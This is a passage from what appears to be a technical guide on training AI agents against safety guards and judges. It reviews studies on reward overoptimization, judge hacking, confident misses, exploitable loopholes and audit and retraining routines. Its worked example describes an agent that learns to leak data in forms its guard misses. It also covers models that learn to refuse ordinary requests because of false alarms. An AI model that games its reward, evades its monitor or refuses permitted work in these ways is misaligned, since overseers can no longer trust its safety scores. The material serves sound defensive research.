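| Leaks that the guard passes | 28 | 17 | 41 |
| Miss rate | 14% | 24% | 41% |
| Passed leaks as a share of all actions | 0.28% | 0.17% | 0.41% |

The miss rate rises in both runs because retyped salaries make up more of the remaining leaks. In run A, fewer leaks get past the guard than before, so training has still made the agent safer. In run B, the agent has switched to retyping salaries, which the guard tends to miss, and more leaks get through. Flags fall by about two thirds in both runs, so a developer who watches only the flags would see the same improvement in each.

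### Training against a fixed scorer

Researchers measured this effect in chat models before they trained agents in this way. Those models learned from a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human labels to follow quality throughout training, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, optimized a language model against a small one and scored the answers with both. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, called the gold score, rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed this curve:

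gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here d measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two). The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the small model's errors reduce them. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so training could go further before the gold score fell.

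Gao and colleagues explain the curve with two effects that resemble the two kinds of drift. First, training partly selects answers that the small model overrates by chance. If the model's score is the true score plus independent random noise, this slows the gains but cannot reverse them. Second, training produces answers unlike those in the small model's training data, and they attribute the decline mainly to this effect. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

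The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work found similar declines in methods that train on preferences directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study gave no explicit law for the amount of training data, so developers cannot use its formula to calculate how many more labels they would need to postpone the peak.

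The same thing happens under GRPO with a language model as the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, with a reward that depended on the probability the judge assigned to the answer being correct. The judge received the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained against three frozen judges from one family. Wang fixed each judge's threshold at the start so that it accepted 80% of correct answers.

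| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in updates 101–150 | Model's accuracy at the start | Model's accuracy after 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right except the last addition. Judges that were more accurate at the start accepted fewer wrong answers by the end, but acceptance of wrong answers rose in all twelve pairings of model and judge. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points of accuracy when the reward came from the correct answers, so its lack of progress with the judge's reward was due to the judge. The 0.5-billion-parameter model made no detectable gain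 with either reward.

Numbers computed from the guard's own verdicts cannot reveal that it is missing more harmful actions. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes a system in which a cheap model answers maths problems, a second model checks the answers, and a stronger model replaces those the checker rejects. The cheap model then trains on the replacements. The checker's estimate of the system's error rate stayed near 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The training had made the cheap model worse. This was a single run without reinforcement learning, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

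The same experiments suggest that a better agent is harder to judge. A fixed checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. Rajput and colleagues attribute the increase to stronger models making subtler errors. If unsafe actions follow this pattern, a guard that is good enough for the office agent at the start may miss more of them as the agent improves.

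### Where the harm goes when a safety judge is the reward

The most detailed study of this problem using a safety score is the November 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues on Jev, a commercial judge. They studied single-turn chat, in which the model answers one prompt and uses no tools. Jev returns only a probability that the response is harmful. If that probability is between 0.07 and 0.93, the verdict counts as uncertain and a stronger judge can decide the case. A harmful response that Jev scores below 0.07 is not checked again. Lee and colleagues call this a *confident miss*, and they designed four stages of checks to find out whether training pushes the scores of harmful responses below 0.07.

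1. **Before training.** The developer freezes the wording of the question and the confidence threshold. The threshold of 0.93 was the lowest at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% correct on 100 human-labelled items.
2. **Offline.** The judge scores human-labelled responses, which shows in which direction it errs. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and confidently flagged no harmless ones.
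3. **During training.** The developer compares the first 50 updates with updates 150 to 299, using other judges to decide which responses are harmful. Confident misses as a percentage of all responses to harmful prompts give the *amount* of passed harm. Confident misses as a percentage of the harmful responses alone give its *share*. The reward passes if the amount clearly falls and fails if it clearly rises.
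4. **Human audit.** Two people label 200 responses from the last 50 updates. Their labels decide the cases in which the change in the amount could be chance.

The offline stage also tested two simple remedies. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses from 11.2% of the harmful responses to 1.9%, but it would have sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge instead of 19%. Adding another guard would not have caught most of the misses, since Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of Jev's 30 and WildGuard, an open guard for chat, missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have shared only about three of Jev's misses.

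Lee and colleagues then trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for 300 updates with GRPO. Each update used eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and about 40% of the prompts were harmful. They tested six kinds of reward with two runs per model, but ran the yes/no and WildGuard rewards only on Llama. Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, measured harm without affecting the reward. The table shows the Llama results, with passed harm measured by Qwen3Guard over the first 50 updates and over updates 150 to 299. The last column gives the percentage of harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test, that the final model complied with. The untrained model complied with 28.7%.

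| Reward on harmful prompts | Passed harm, run 1 (%) | Passed harm, run 2 (%) | HarmBench, runs 1 and 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48 → 0.54 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 4.0, 15.3 |
| Jev's probability, plus a helpfulness score on other prompts | 1.25 → 0.47 | 1.43 → 0.47 | 1.7, 3.3 |
| Jev's verdict as yes or no | 2.41 → 3.93 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 16.3, 16.7 |
| Jev's probability, with GPT-4o mini deciding uncertain cases | 1.58 → 2.59 | 1.65 → 2.27 | 2.3, 9.7 |
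| GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdict | 1.67 → 2.71 | 2.17 → 2.60 | 6.0, 7.7 |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 4.0, 6.3 |

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, including the runs with a helpfulness score and three extra Llama runs with different training settings. The amount of passed harm fell in all 11, and in seven the fall was too large to be chance, but the share of harmful responses that passed rose in nine. In run 1 of the first row, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of responses to harmful prompts. Passed harm fell more slowly, so its share rose from 14% to 18%, as in run A of the office example. A developer who tracked only the share would have stopped this run even though it was making the model safer.

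The yes/no reward produced the pattern of run B. The amount of passed harm rose by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 in the other, although the judge was the same. Compliance with HarmBench requests still fell to about 16%, so comparing benchmark scores from before and after training would have made the reward look sound. One likely reason for the rise in passed harm is that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Under the yes/no reward, 92% of the groups with harmful prompts had equal rewards, compared with 70 to 75% under the probability reward. When the yes/no rewards differed, their standard deviation was about seven times larger than under the probability reward.

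The rise was largest on medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with about one point on the other prompts. Lee and colleagues made this split after seeing the results, and the gpt-oss results showed no significant change on the health prompts, so the split only hints at where the weakness is.

When WildGuard provided the reward, the two reference judges disagreed. Qwen3Guard found almost no change in either run. According to gpt-oss, passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, which was significant, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, which was not. Most of the responses behind the rise start with a refusal and then give the user what they asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. A developer who used only Qwen3Guard as a reference would have concluded that the run was successful, so an audit needs at least two judges that make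 different kinds of mistakes.

#### Stronger judges and human labels

Sending uncertain cases to GPT-4o mini did not stop the drift on Llama. Passed harm rose in both runs, although either rise could be due to chance, and Llama refused more borderline but harmless requests. On Qwen, passed harm fell in both runs. GPT-4o mini is a useful second judge only where Jev is uncertain, because it agreed with Jev's confident verdicts 97 to 98% of the time.

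The human audit covered two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. Of 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overstated the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold. The human annotators agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they never both called the same confident miss harmful. The remaining harm in these runs seems to be in borderline cases. The audit covered only the last 50 updates, so it cannot show whether the true amount rose or fell.

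Across the whole audit, people labelled ten of Jev's confident misses as harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, which was the same for both. Where Jev was uncertain, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful responses and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o mini caught seven and wrongly flagged 58%. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result weakens the usual assumption that a stronger judge catches whatever a weaker one misses. A guard distilled from a large judge probably shares even more misses with that judge.

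Training on Jev's probability alone also made the models less helpful. Llama won only 23% and 34% of comparisons against its untrained version on general instructions. Adding a helpfulness score on the harmless prompts raised these figures to 59% and 53%.

#### When the judge itself changes

Commercial judges change too. Jev was updated from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0 during the study. Rescoring all 4,324 offline items with the new version cost 14 cents, and the two versions agreed on 98.2 to 99.3% of the items in each dataset. The new version had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one, and neither had a confident false alarm.

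Reapplying the threshold rule would have lowered the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two calibration items. Lee and colleagues kept 0.93, which still met the rule. They recommend repeating the offline and training checks after a version change, and all four stages after switching to a different judge. The same applies to the large judge that audits the office agent's guard. If the provider updates that judge during a run, a change in the audit results could come from the judge rather than the agent.

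### Predicting which weakness training will find

The Jev study detects drift after it has begun. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict it before training. They studied judges that compare a model's maths answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics at all, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be right. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns of this kind and defined the *exposure* of each one:

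exposure = 256 · (share of the starting model's answers that follow the pattern) · (share of those that the judge wrongly accepts)

Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers among the 256 in each update at the start of training. A pattern the judge always accepts has no exposure if the model never produces it.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model produced one of these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in the data for a short round of fine-tuning. Each pattern appeared in 0.3% of the examples under one seed, 1.2% under another and 4% under a third. They ran GRPO for 300 updates in 36 main runs with seven judges, including three runs with no planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test outputs that followed it, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage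 points in two tests in a row.

The model exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Ranking the patterns by how often the judge accepted them would have predicted the first one exploited in six of those runs. In five of the 12, the first pattern exploited ranked highest on neither factor alone.

Further runs with only two planted patterns tested the formula more directly. The table shows one run from each of two pairings, with the patterns labelled A, B and C.

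| Run | Pattern | Share of the model's answers | Share that the judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Pattern B lost when the model produced it rarely and won when it was more frequent, although the judge was equally weak against it in both runs. The prediction held in all six runs of this kind. The time to exploitation was also roughly predictable, at about 280 updates divided by the exposure in the main runs and somewhat less in the two-pattern runs.

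The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept the planted patterns far more often.

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO gives a rewarded answer in a group of eight this advantage, where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts:

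advantage = √(7 · (1 − q) / (8 · q))

Early in training, the judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.9. They accepted about 64% of answers to easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.7. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore has more than twice the effect on problems where the model has few honest ways to score. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, but the difference remained when Lyu and colleagues looked at problems from one source.

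Exposure predicts only which pattern emerges first in training. In three of the six two-pattern runs, another pattern spread later, and the judge accepted it more often than the first. Two of these were main runs, and in the third a rule blocked one of the patterns. Some of the later patterns had an exposure of only about 1 at the start. Ranking patterns by exposure before training therefore cannot replace checks during training.

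No one has tested exposure on a safety guard, so applying it to the office agent is an inference. A maths judge that accepts an empty answer gives it the full reward, but a guard that passes an unsafe action just doesn't penalise it, so the agent gains only if the action also helps it finish the task. The same multiplication can still rank the two kinds of leak. In an update of 2,304 actions at the starting rates, the guard passes 1.8 of the roughly 37 leaks with the sheet attached and 4.6 of the roughly nine with the salaries retyped. The retyped leak is a quarter as common but has 2.5 times the exposure, so a developer should add examples of it to the guard's training data before the run starts.

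The result on hard problems suggests watching most closely the tasks that the agent rarely completes safely. For example, most attempts to send the finance team a budget summary may fail because the team needs figures that only the full workbook contains. If the guard passes an attempt that sends the workbook, that attempt earns much more reward than most others in its group, and GRPO reinforces it strongly. When the agent can usually send the summary safely, a leak that the guard passes has little advantage over the other attempts.

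### A monitoring routine

The labels from the random audit that sets the multiplier, about 108 per update, can also reveal drift if the developer pools them over many updates. The number of audited actions required in each of two periods, or *windows*, is:

n = 7.84 · [p₁ · (1 − p₁) + p₂ · (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are passed harm as a share of all actions in each of the two windows. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 0.5% to 1%, n is about 4,700. The table gives other cases and what each would cost with GPT-6.2 Astra at 3.4 cents per scattered action.

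| Rise in passed harm | Audited actions per window | Cost per window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28% to 0.41% (run B of the office agent) | 32,000 | $1,070 |
| 0.28% to 0.56% | 8,400 | $280 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 4,700 | $160 |
| 0.95% to 2.01% (the WildGuard run, according to gpt-oss) | 2,000 | $70 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,100 | $40 |

At 108 audited actions per update, a window of 4,700 actions takes 44 updates, so a run of 400 updates has nine such windows. The Jev study had about 5,100 responses to harmful prompts in its first 50 updates, and even with that many, four of the 11 falls were too small to separate from chance. A developer would learn almost nothing about the harmful actions a guard passes from an audit of a few hundred actions.

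Sampling by tool makes the audit more sensitive for the same number of audited actions. Both kinds of leak happen through messages sent outside the office, and one action in nine is a message. Among messages, the rise in run B is from 2.5% to 3.7%, and detecting it takes about 3,400 audited messages instead of 32,000 audited actions. The developer still needs a smaller random sample of the other actions, because the agent could start leaking through another tool, such as the shared folder.

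Within each tool, the sample should be random rather than aimed at suspicious actions. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches while training small chat models. Its targeted audit checked responses that one reward model rated much higher than another did. The threshold was set to check 5% of responses, but the share rose to 8.2% as the chat model changed, while the share checked by random audits stayed fixed. Per audit, the two approaches improved the chat model about equally. The chat model may also have started learning to stay just under the targeted audit's threshold. It produced 3.7% more responses there than expected, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, though the difference could be chance.

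If the trainer also uses the audit's verdicts to penalize the agent, frequent small penalties work better than rare large ones. Wang and colleagues kept the average penalty constant and varied how often they audited. Models audited on 20% of responses won 71.4% of comparisons with the starting model. Models audited on 2%, with a penalty ten times larger, won 67.2%, hardly more than the 66.6% with no audit. This is probably partly because a rare, large penalty dominates the update in which it occurs.

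For the office agent, the routine would be as follows.

1. Before training, list the ways in which the agent could break each rule. Sample several thousand actions from the starting agent, measure how often it does each of these things and how often the guard passes them, and rank them by exposure. Lyu and colleagues found that 4,000 samples were enough to find every pattern that could win.
2. Freeze the guard's threshold and the auditing judge's prompt. Store a few thousand labelled actions, and rescore them whenever the provider updates the judge.
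3. Audit a fixed number of random actions in every update, with at most one from any attempt. A window of 44 updates contains 11,264 attempts, so this limit is easy to meet.
4. At the end of each window, compute the amount and the share of passed harm, the false alarm rate for each tool, and the mix of tools and tasks.
5. Compare each window with the first one, and look at hard tasks separately.

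A full run compares eight later windows with the first, so even if nothing changes, there is an 18% chance that at least one shows a significant rise. Waiting for a second window to confirm the rise removes most of these false alarms but lets real drift continue for another 44 updates. If breaking a rule would do serious harm, the developer should investigate the first significant rise.

The amount should decide whether the run needs attention. If it falls while the share rises, training is working, and the remaining unsafe actions are the best source of new examples for the guard. If the amount rises, the next step is to find out whether the guard or the agent has changed. The developer can apply the current miss rate for each kind of violation to the original mix:

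fixed-mix miss rate = sum over kinds of (share of violations at the start) · (miss rate now)

In run B the fixed-mix miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, the same as at the start, although the actual miss rate has reached 41%. The guard still catches each kind of leak as often as before, but the agent now commits more of the kind the guard often misses. If the fixed-mix rate rises, the agent is committing the old kinds of violation in ways unfamiliar to the guard. The formula leaves out any kind of violation that was absent from the first window, so new kinds need a separate count. The estimate is rough because, if 2% of actions are unsafe, 4,700 audited actions contain only about 94 violations.

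An audit by the judge used to train the guard misses the errors they share, so a judge from another developer should label the same actions. People should review every action that the guard passed and either judge flagged, and label a random sample of the actions that all three passed. If they find nothing unsafe in a sample of 600, the true rate is probably below 0.5%. That could still be higher than the rate of harmful actions the guard passed for the office agent at the start. A slow rise in violations that all three models miss could therefore go unnoticed for a whole run, so rules whose violation would have severe consequences also need an executable check.

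## Retraining the guard during a run

When the guard drifts, the developer can retrain it on the agent's recent actions and put the new version into the run. The agent keeps changing afterwards, so the procedure has to work more than once.

### One round of retraining

Suppose the developer retrains the office agent's guard after a window of 44 updates. In that time the agent has taken about 101,000 actions, and the large judge has labelled about 4,700 of them for the random audit.

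1. Collect actions, with their prefixes, from this window only.
2. Choose which ones the judge labels. The random audit has already supplied 4,700. Add 1,500 actions on which the guard was uncertain and 1,500 of a kind that has become much more common since the first window, such as scripts. The 3,000 extra labels cost about $100 at 3.4 cents each.
3. Set aside half of the audited actions for testing, and mix the other new labels with saved examples from the original training data and every earlier round.
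4. Train the current guard on the mixture, briefly and at a low learning rate.
5. Compare the old and new guards on the actions set aside and on a frozen set of labelled actions that never changes.
6. If the new guard is better, install it between two updates, and store the guard's version number with every score.

A guard retrained only on old actions learns nothing about the agent's new ones. *CoRe* (2026), which trains a video generator, argues that a fixed reward model fails because it gets no supervision on the new kinds of samples the generator produces as it trains. *CoRe* therefore refits the reward model on the generator's current samples.

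The three ways of choosing actions make up for each other's gaps. The actions the guard is unsure about leave out the leaks it confidently passes. Random actions include those leaks but contain few violations of any kind. Actions of a newly common kind include the scripts, but would not include salaries retyped into an ordinary message.

The judge's labels need their own check because every later round reuses them. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a related system that saves a judge's verdicts on agent actions and shows them to the judge as precedents. Saving every verdict raised accuracy on the hard cases by only two percentage points and could corrupt the judge's verdicts on a whole category of threat. Saving only the verdicts on which two judges agreed raised accuracy from 70% to 84% and the share of saved verdicts that were correct from 70% to 97%.

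Without the saved examples, the guard could stop recognizing attached salary sheets while it learns about retyped salaries, and the agent could go back to attaching the sheet. The developer should save safe examples too, or each round will push the guard further towards flagging everything.

A frozen test set shows whether a new version of the guard has become worse at something the old one could do, but it can't show that the new version is safe to train against. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling chatbot on a reward model that predicts which replies psychologists would prefer. The chatbot learned habits that the reward model overrated, such as opening about 60% of its replies with "Okay". The researchers retrained the reward model with 15,000 extra comparisons that ranked replies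 with these habits below good ones, and its test accuracy went from 78.5% to 78.6%. In a new run against the retrained model, the chatbot's score on an outside benchmark again rose and then fell, and most of its bad habits were new.

### Ten rounds in AgentPolicyForge

The most complete published example for tool calls is AgentPolicyForge, in which Shang and colleagues train a 14-billion-parameter guard in ten rounds, each on new calls. Each round starts from 200 planned actions, half of which break a written rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as an attacker and writes four requests for each rule-breaking action and one for each harmless action, for 500 attempts in total.

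Claude Sonnet 5 plays the agent without knowing the rules, so it usually proposes whatever call the request asks for. The current guard judges each call, and a sandbox then runs it even if the guard would have blocked it. Sonnet 5 then labels the call, this time using the rules and the execution result. The guard trains on that label but reads only what was available before the call ran. Shang and colleagues discard calls that fail, that don't match the request, or that a rule-checking program can't decide.

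The target for each round is 320 training examples, half safe and half unsafe. They include violations the guard missed, violations it caught, and examples from earlier rounds. Safe calls the guard wrongly blocked make up 15–20% of the safe half when there are enough of them. Filtering left only 130 to 170 examples per round, and the guard took ten small training steps on them.

The attacker draws on an archive of strategies for wording requests. The archive grew from 18 strategies to 25 in the main run and was kept at 18 in a comparison run. New strategies were added only after a trial on training scenarios. To be added, most had to get violations past the guard that the old strategies had not.

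The guards then judged the same 1,070 recorded episodes from PolicyGym, half of which contained violations. A guard can pass a call, have it verified or block it. The table shows the results when only a block verdict stops the call and when a verify verdict stops it too.

| Guard | Attacks that got through | Harmless episodes blocked | Attacks that got through, every flag blocks | Harmless episodes blocked, every flag blocks |
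|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, same prompt | 19.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| Ten rounds, fixed archive | 10.8% | 6.7% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Ten rounds, growing archive | 8.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 12.5% |

Ten rounds of retraining cut the number of successful attacks by more than half and roughly doubled the number of harmless episodes wrongly blocked. For comparison, an agent with the rules in its prompt and no guard let 14.8% of attacks succeed and refused 8.8% of harmless requests.

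Compared with the fixed archive, the growing one reduced successful attacks by 24.1% but wrongly blocked 0.75 percentage points more harmless episodes. This advantage disappears when every flag leads to a block. Of the 15 attacks that only the growing-archive guard stopped, the fixed-archive guard had flagged 13 for verification. The source of the gain is also unclear. The four main additions to the archive concerned time limits and access to one's own records, but more than half of the net gain came from rules about protected account numbers. Each condition had only one training run.

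The right-hand columns matter more for someone who wants to turn flags into a training penalty. Ten rounds of training barely changed the share of violating calls the guard flagged, from 96.7% to 96.8%, and lowered its false alarm rate on single calls from 6.6% to 5.3%. Training mostly made the guard block more of the calls it already flagged, so a trainer that penalizes every flag would have gained a modest drop in false alarms.

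The agent was frozen throughout and only the requests changed, so the experiment shows that a guard can improve from small batches of fresh, checked examples, but not that it can keep up with an agent that is rewarded during training for getting past it. On 180 cases from a simulated environment outside the training domain, the ten-round guard let through 2% of the violations, down from 20%, but blocked 48% of the compliant calls, up from 34%.

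### Judges that change while a policy trains

Researchers in other fields have tested retraining against a policy that is still learning. *VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving model with GRPO to explain and choose its manoeuvres. Claude Opus 5 took 21 seconds to judge each explanation, which was too slow for this training, so a 2-billion-parameter student model learned to reproduce its scores in 0.07 seconds.

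The first student's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on ordinary driving scenes, but only 0.07 on difficult scenes that the improved driving model handled badly. People and Opus then worked through the disputed cases and revised the scoring rules, and a new student reached 0.74 on the difficult scenes. The researchers kept all the earlier cases and rejected any revision that made the judge much worse on them.

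Better judges also produced better driving models. A separate, fixed evaluator gave the untrained driving model 60.6 points. Training on randomly chosen scenes lowered the score to 58.7 with the first student as the judge, but raised it to 65.3 with the second and 68.5 with the third. Each round restarted the driving model from the same weights, so the judge never changed during a run.

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated the reward model after every GRPO step while training on maths problems. With a fixed reward model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps, while its reward jumped to nearly 1. Its average accuracy on five tests fell from 54.9% before training to 38.9% according to the paper, though the five scores listed there average 29.2%. With the updated reward model, the average rose to 58.0%, and the reward model's accuracy on a frozen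 benchmark stayed near 89.7%.

The updates worked partly because the labels came from outside the reward model. A rule-based checker, right 96% of the time when it accepts an answer, supplied the correct examples, and a language model turned these into wrong ones. Training on the checker's verdicts alone, which requires no retraining of a reward model, gave 57.5%, half a point less than the full method. Where an executable check covers a safety rule, a developer should use the check directly.

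Most of an agent's rules have no such check, so their labels come from a judge with blind spots. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a new exploit that is harder to detect. Even with repeated retraining, people still need to review some of the actions that both the guard and the judge pass.

### Changing versions without corrupting the cost

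Installing a new guard changes the measured cost even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose that at update 200 the office agent breaks a rule in 5% of its actions, the most its budget allows, and the multiplier has settled at 1.5. The developer then replaces version 1 of the guard with a more accurate version 2.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 21.6% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 13.6% | 10% |
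| Share of the agent's actions flagged | 24.8% | 14.0% |
| False flags in a safe nine-action attempt | 1.94 | 0.90 |
| Flags that one leak adds | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Cost advantage of a leaking attempt in a safe group | about 0.5 | about 0.8 |

All the attempts in a GRPO group need scores from the same version of the guard. If version 1 scores four safe attempts at a task and version 2 scores the other four, the first four have 1.04 more flags on average, which is more than a leak adds under either version. Subtracting the group average does not remove this difference, so the agent would learn from chance differences in behaviour between the two sets of attempts.

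A group of attempts can easily end up with scores from two versions of the guard when the agent makes its attempts while the trainer is still updating. Baldo and colleagues avoid most of this by applying new penalties only from the next batch and discarding attempts that are more than eight updates old. The guard's trainer can instead rescore the whole group whenever this happens. Rescoring an entire update takes 79 seconds with 256 verdicts computed at a time.

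The developer also has to measure the new guard's error rates before comparing the agent's violation rate with the budget. If the trainer corrects version 2's flags with version 1's error rates, the estimated violation rate is (0.140 − 0.216) / 0.648 = −12%, which is impossible. A trainer that compares raw flags with a raised budget has a more dangerous problem, because the error is harder to notice. Under version 1, the 5% budget corresponds to a flag rate of 24.8%. If the developer keeps that threshold for version 2, the agent can break rules in (0.248 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 18.5% of its actions before the flag rate reaches the threshold.

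The correct budget for version 2 is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14%. The developer can measure version 2's false alarm rate to within about 1.2 percentage points using the 2,350 audited actions it set aside. Those actions contain too few violations to measure the miss rate well, so the developer also needs to use stored violations. If the random audit sets the multiplier, as the previous sections recommend, switching to version 2 doesn't affect the measured average.

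Changing the guard also affects monitoring, because passed harm depends on which actions the guard passes. A drop after the change may come entirely from the new guard. To compare windows under one version, the developer should run version 2 on the stored audit actions from earlier windows. This needs no new calls to the judge.

The remaining decision is what to do with the multiplier. In a trainer that normalizes cost, a leak now gets a penalty of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, compared with 0.75 before the change. There are three options:

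- Rescaling the multiplier by 0.5 / 0.8, to about 0.94, keeps the penalty for a leak at 0.75. This is the best default, since the agent was meeting its budget at that penalty.
- Keeping it at 1.5 makes the agent more cautious than the budget requires. If violations then fall to 2%, the multiplier declines by only 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 per update and takes about 370 updates to reach 0.94. A developer may accept this when the rules concern serious harm.
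- Resetting it to zero removes the penalty just as the agent meets a new guard. Even if violations rose to 10%, the multiplier would climb by 0.0025 per update and need about 375 updates to recover.

If the new guard separates safe and unsafe actions less well than the old one, rescaling raises the multiplier. The developer should then ask why the new version is replacing the old one.

The flagging threshold is also worth rechecking after retraining. Lee and colleagues could keep theirs after a judge update, but retraining changes a guard much more than that update changed their judge, so the old threshold is more likely to fail.

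### How often to retrain

In the example run of 400 updates, the random audit makes 43,200 calls to the large judge whether or not the guard is retrained. The table also includes 3,000 calls for each of the two retrainings that the audit is assumed to trigger.

| Schedule | Retrainings | Judge calls | Bill with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 44 updates | 8 | 67,200 | $2,260 |
| When the audit finds a rise in passed harm | 2 | 49,200 | $1,650 |
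| None | 0 | 43,200 | $1,450 |

All three cost far less than the $19,400 for judging every action. The retraining itself adds at most about $24 each time, the cost of both stages of StepGuard's training. The main drawbacks of a fixed schedule are that it requires testing a new guard and adjusting the budget and multiplier eight times, and that each new guard may be worse than the last in a way the tests miss.

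A triggered schedule avoids most of that work, but it depends on the audit detecting the problem. If the agent gradually switches to retyping salaries, the run will probably end before the audit detects the rise in harmful actions that the guard passes. Zhou and colleagues use a trigger that doesn't require counting rare events. Every 150 updates, they compare the judge's scores with the fixed evaluator's and revise the judge if progress has stalled or the scores have diverged. The office agent's developer could similarly compare the guard's flag rate with the judge's violation rate. If the flag rate falls and the violation rate doesn't, the agent is learning to avoid flags.

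Keeping the guard frozen is reasonable for a short run. *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, trains its judge with reinforcement learning and then freezes it before the agent starts training. Freezing is riskier in longer runs because a frozen judge tends to accept more wrong answers as training goes on, as in Wang's maths experiments.

For the office agent, the best plan is to retrain at the first significant rise in passed harm and once near the middle of the run regardless. Random variation may trigger an unnecessary retraining, but that wastes only about $125 and an afternoon of testing. The scheduled retraining is for slow drift that the audit cannot detect.

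### When to stop instead

If people find violations among the actions that the large judge passed, the developer should pause the run and correct the judge before it labels more actions. The run should also stop if the retrained guard does no better than the old one on recent actions, or if the guard starts passing more harm again in the period after it is updated. A second rise suggests that the agent is finding weaknesses faster than retraining removes them. If breaking a rule would do serious harm, one confirmed violation that earned reward because the guard passed it is enough reason to stop.

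Falling task success is another reason to stop. If the agent starts refusing ordinary requests and the audit shows few real violations, the guard's false alarms are training the agent to refuse, and more updates will make it refuse more.

A better guard doesn't undo what the agent has already learned. After retyped salaries have gone unpenalized for 44 updates, the agent may use them in most of its attempts, and GRPO can discourage a behaviour only if some attempts in the group avoid it. The developer should save the agent at the end of every window and, after a serious rise, resume training with the new guard from the last version saved before the rise.

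Restarting from the beginning is cleaner but gives the agent a full run to find the new guard's weaknesses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar control and pandemic policy. New policies trained on a repaired reward function did nearly as well as possible in all three, but in the blood-sugar simulation performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training the new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, so a guard retrained over 400 updates should not go straight into a run of 2,000.
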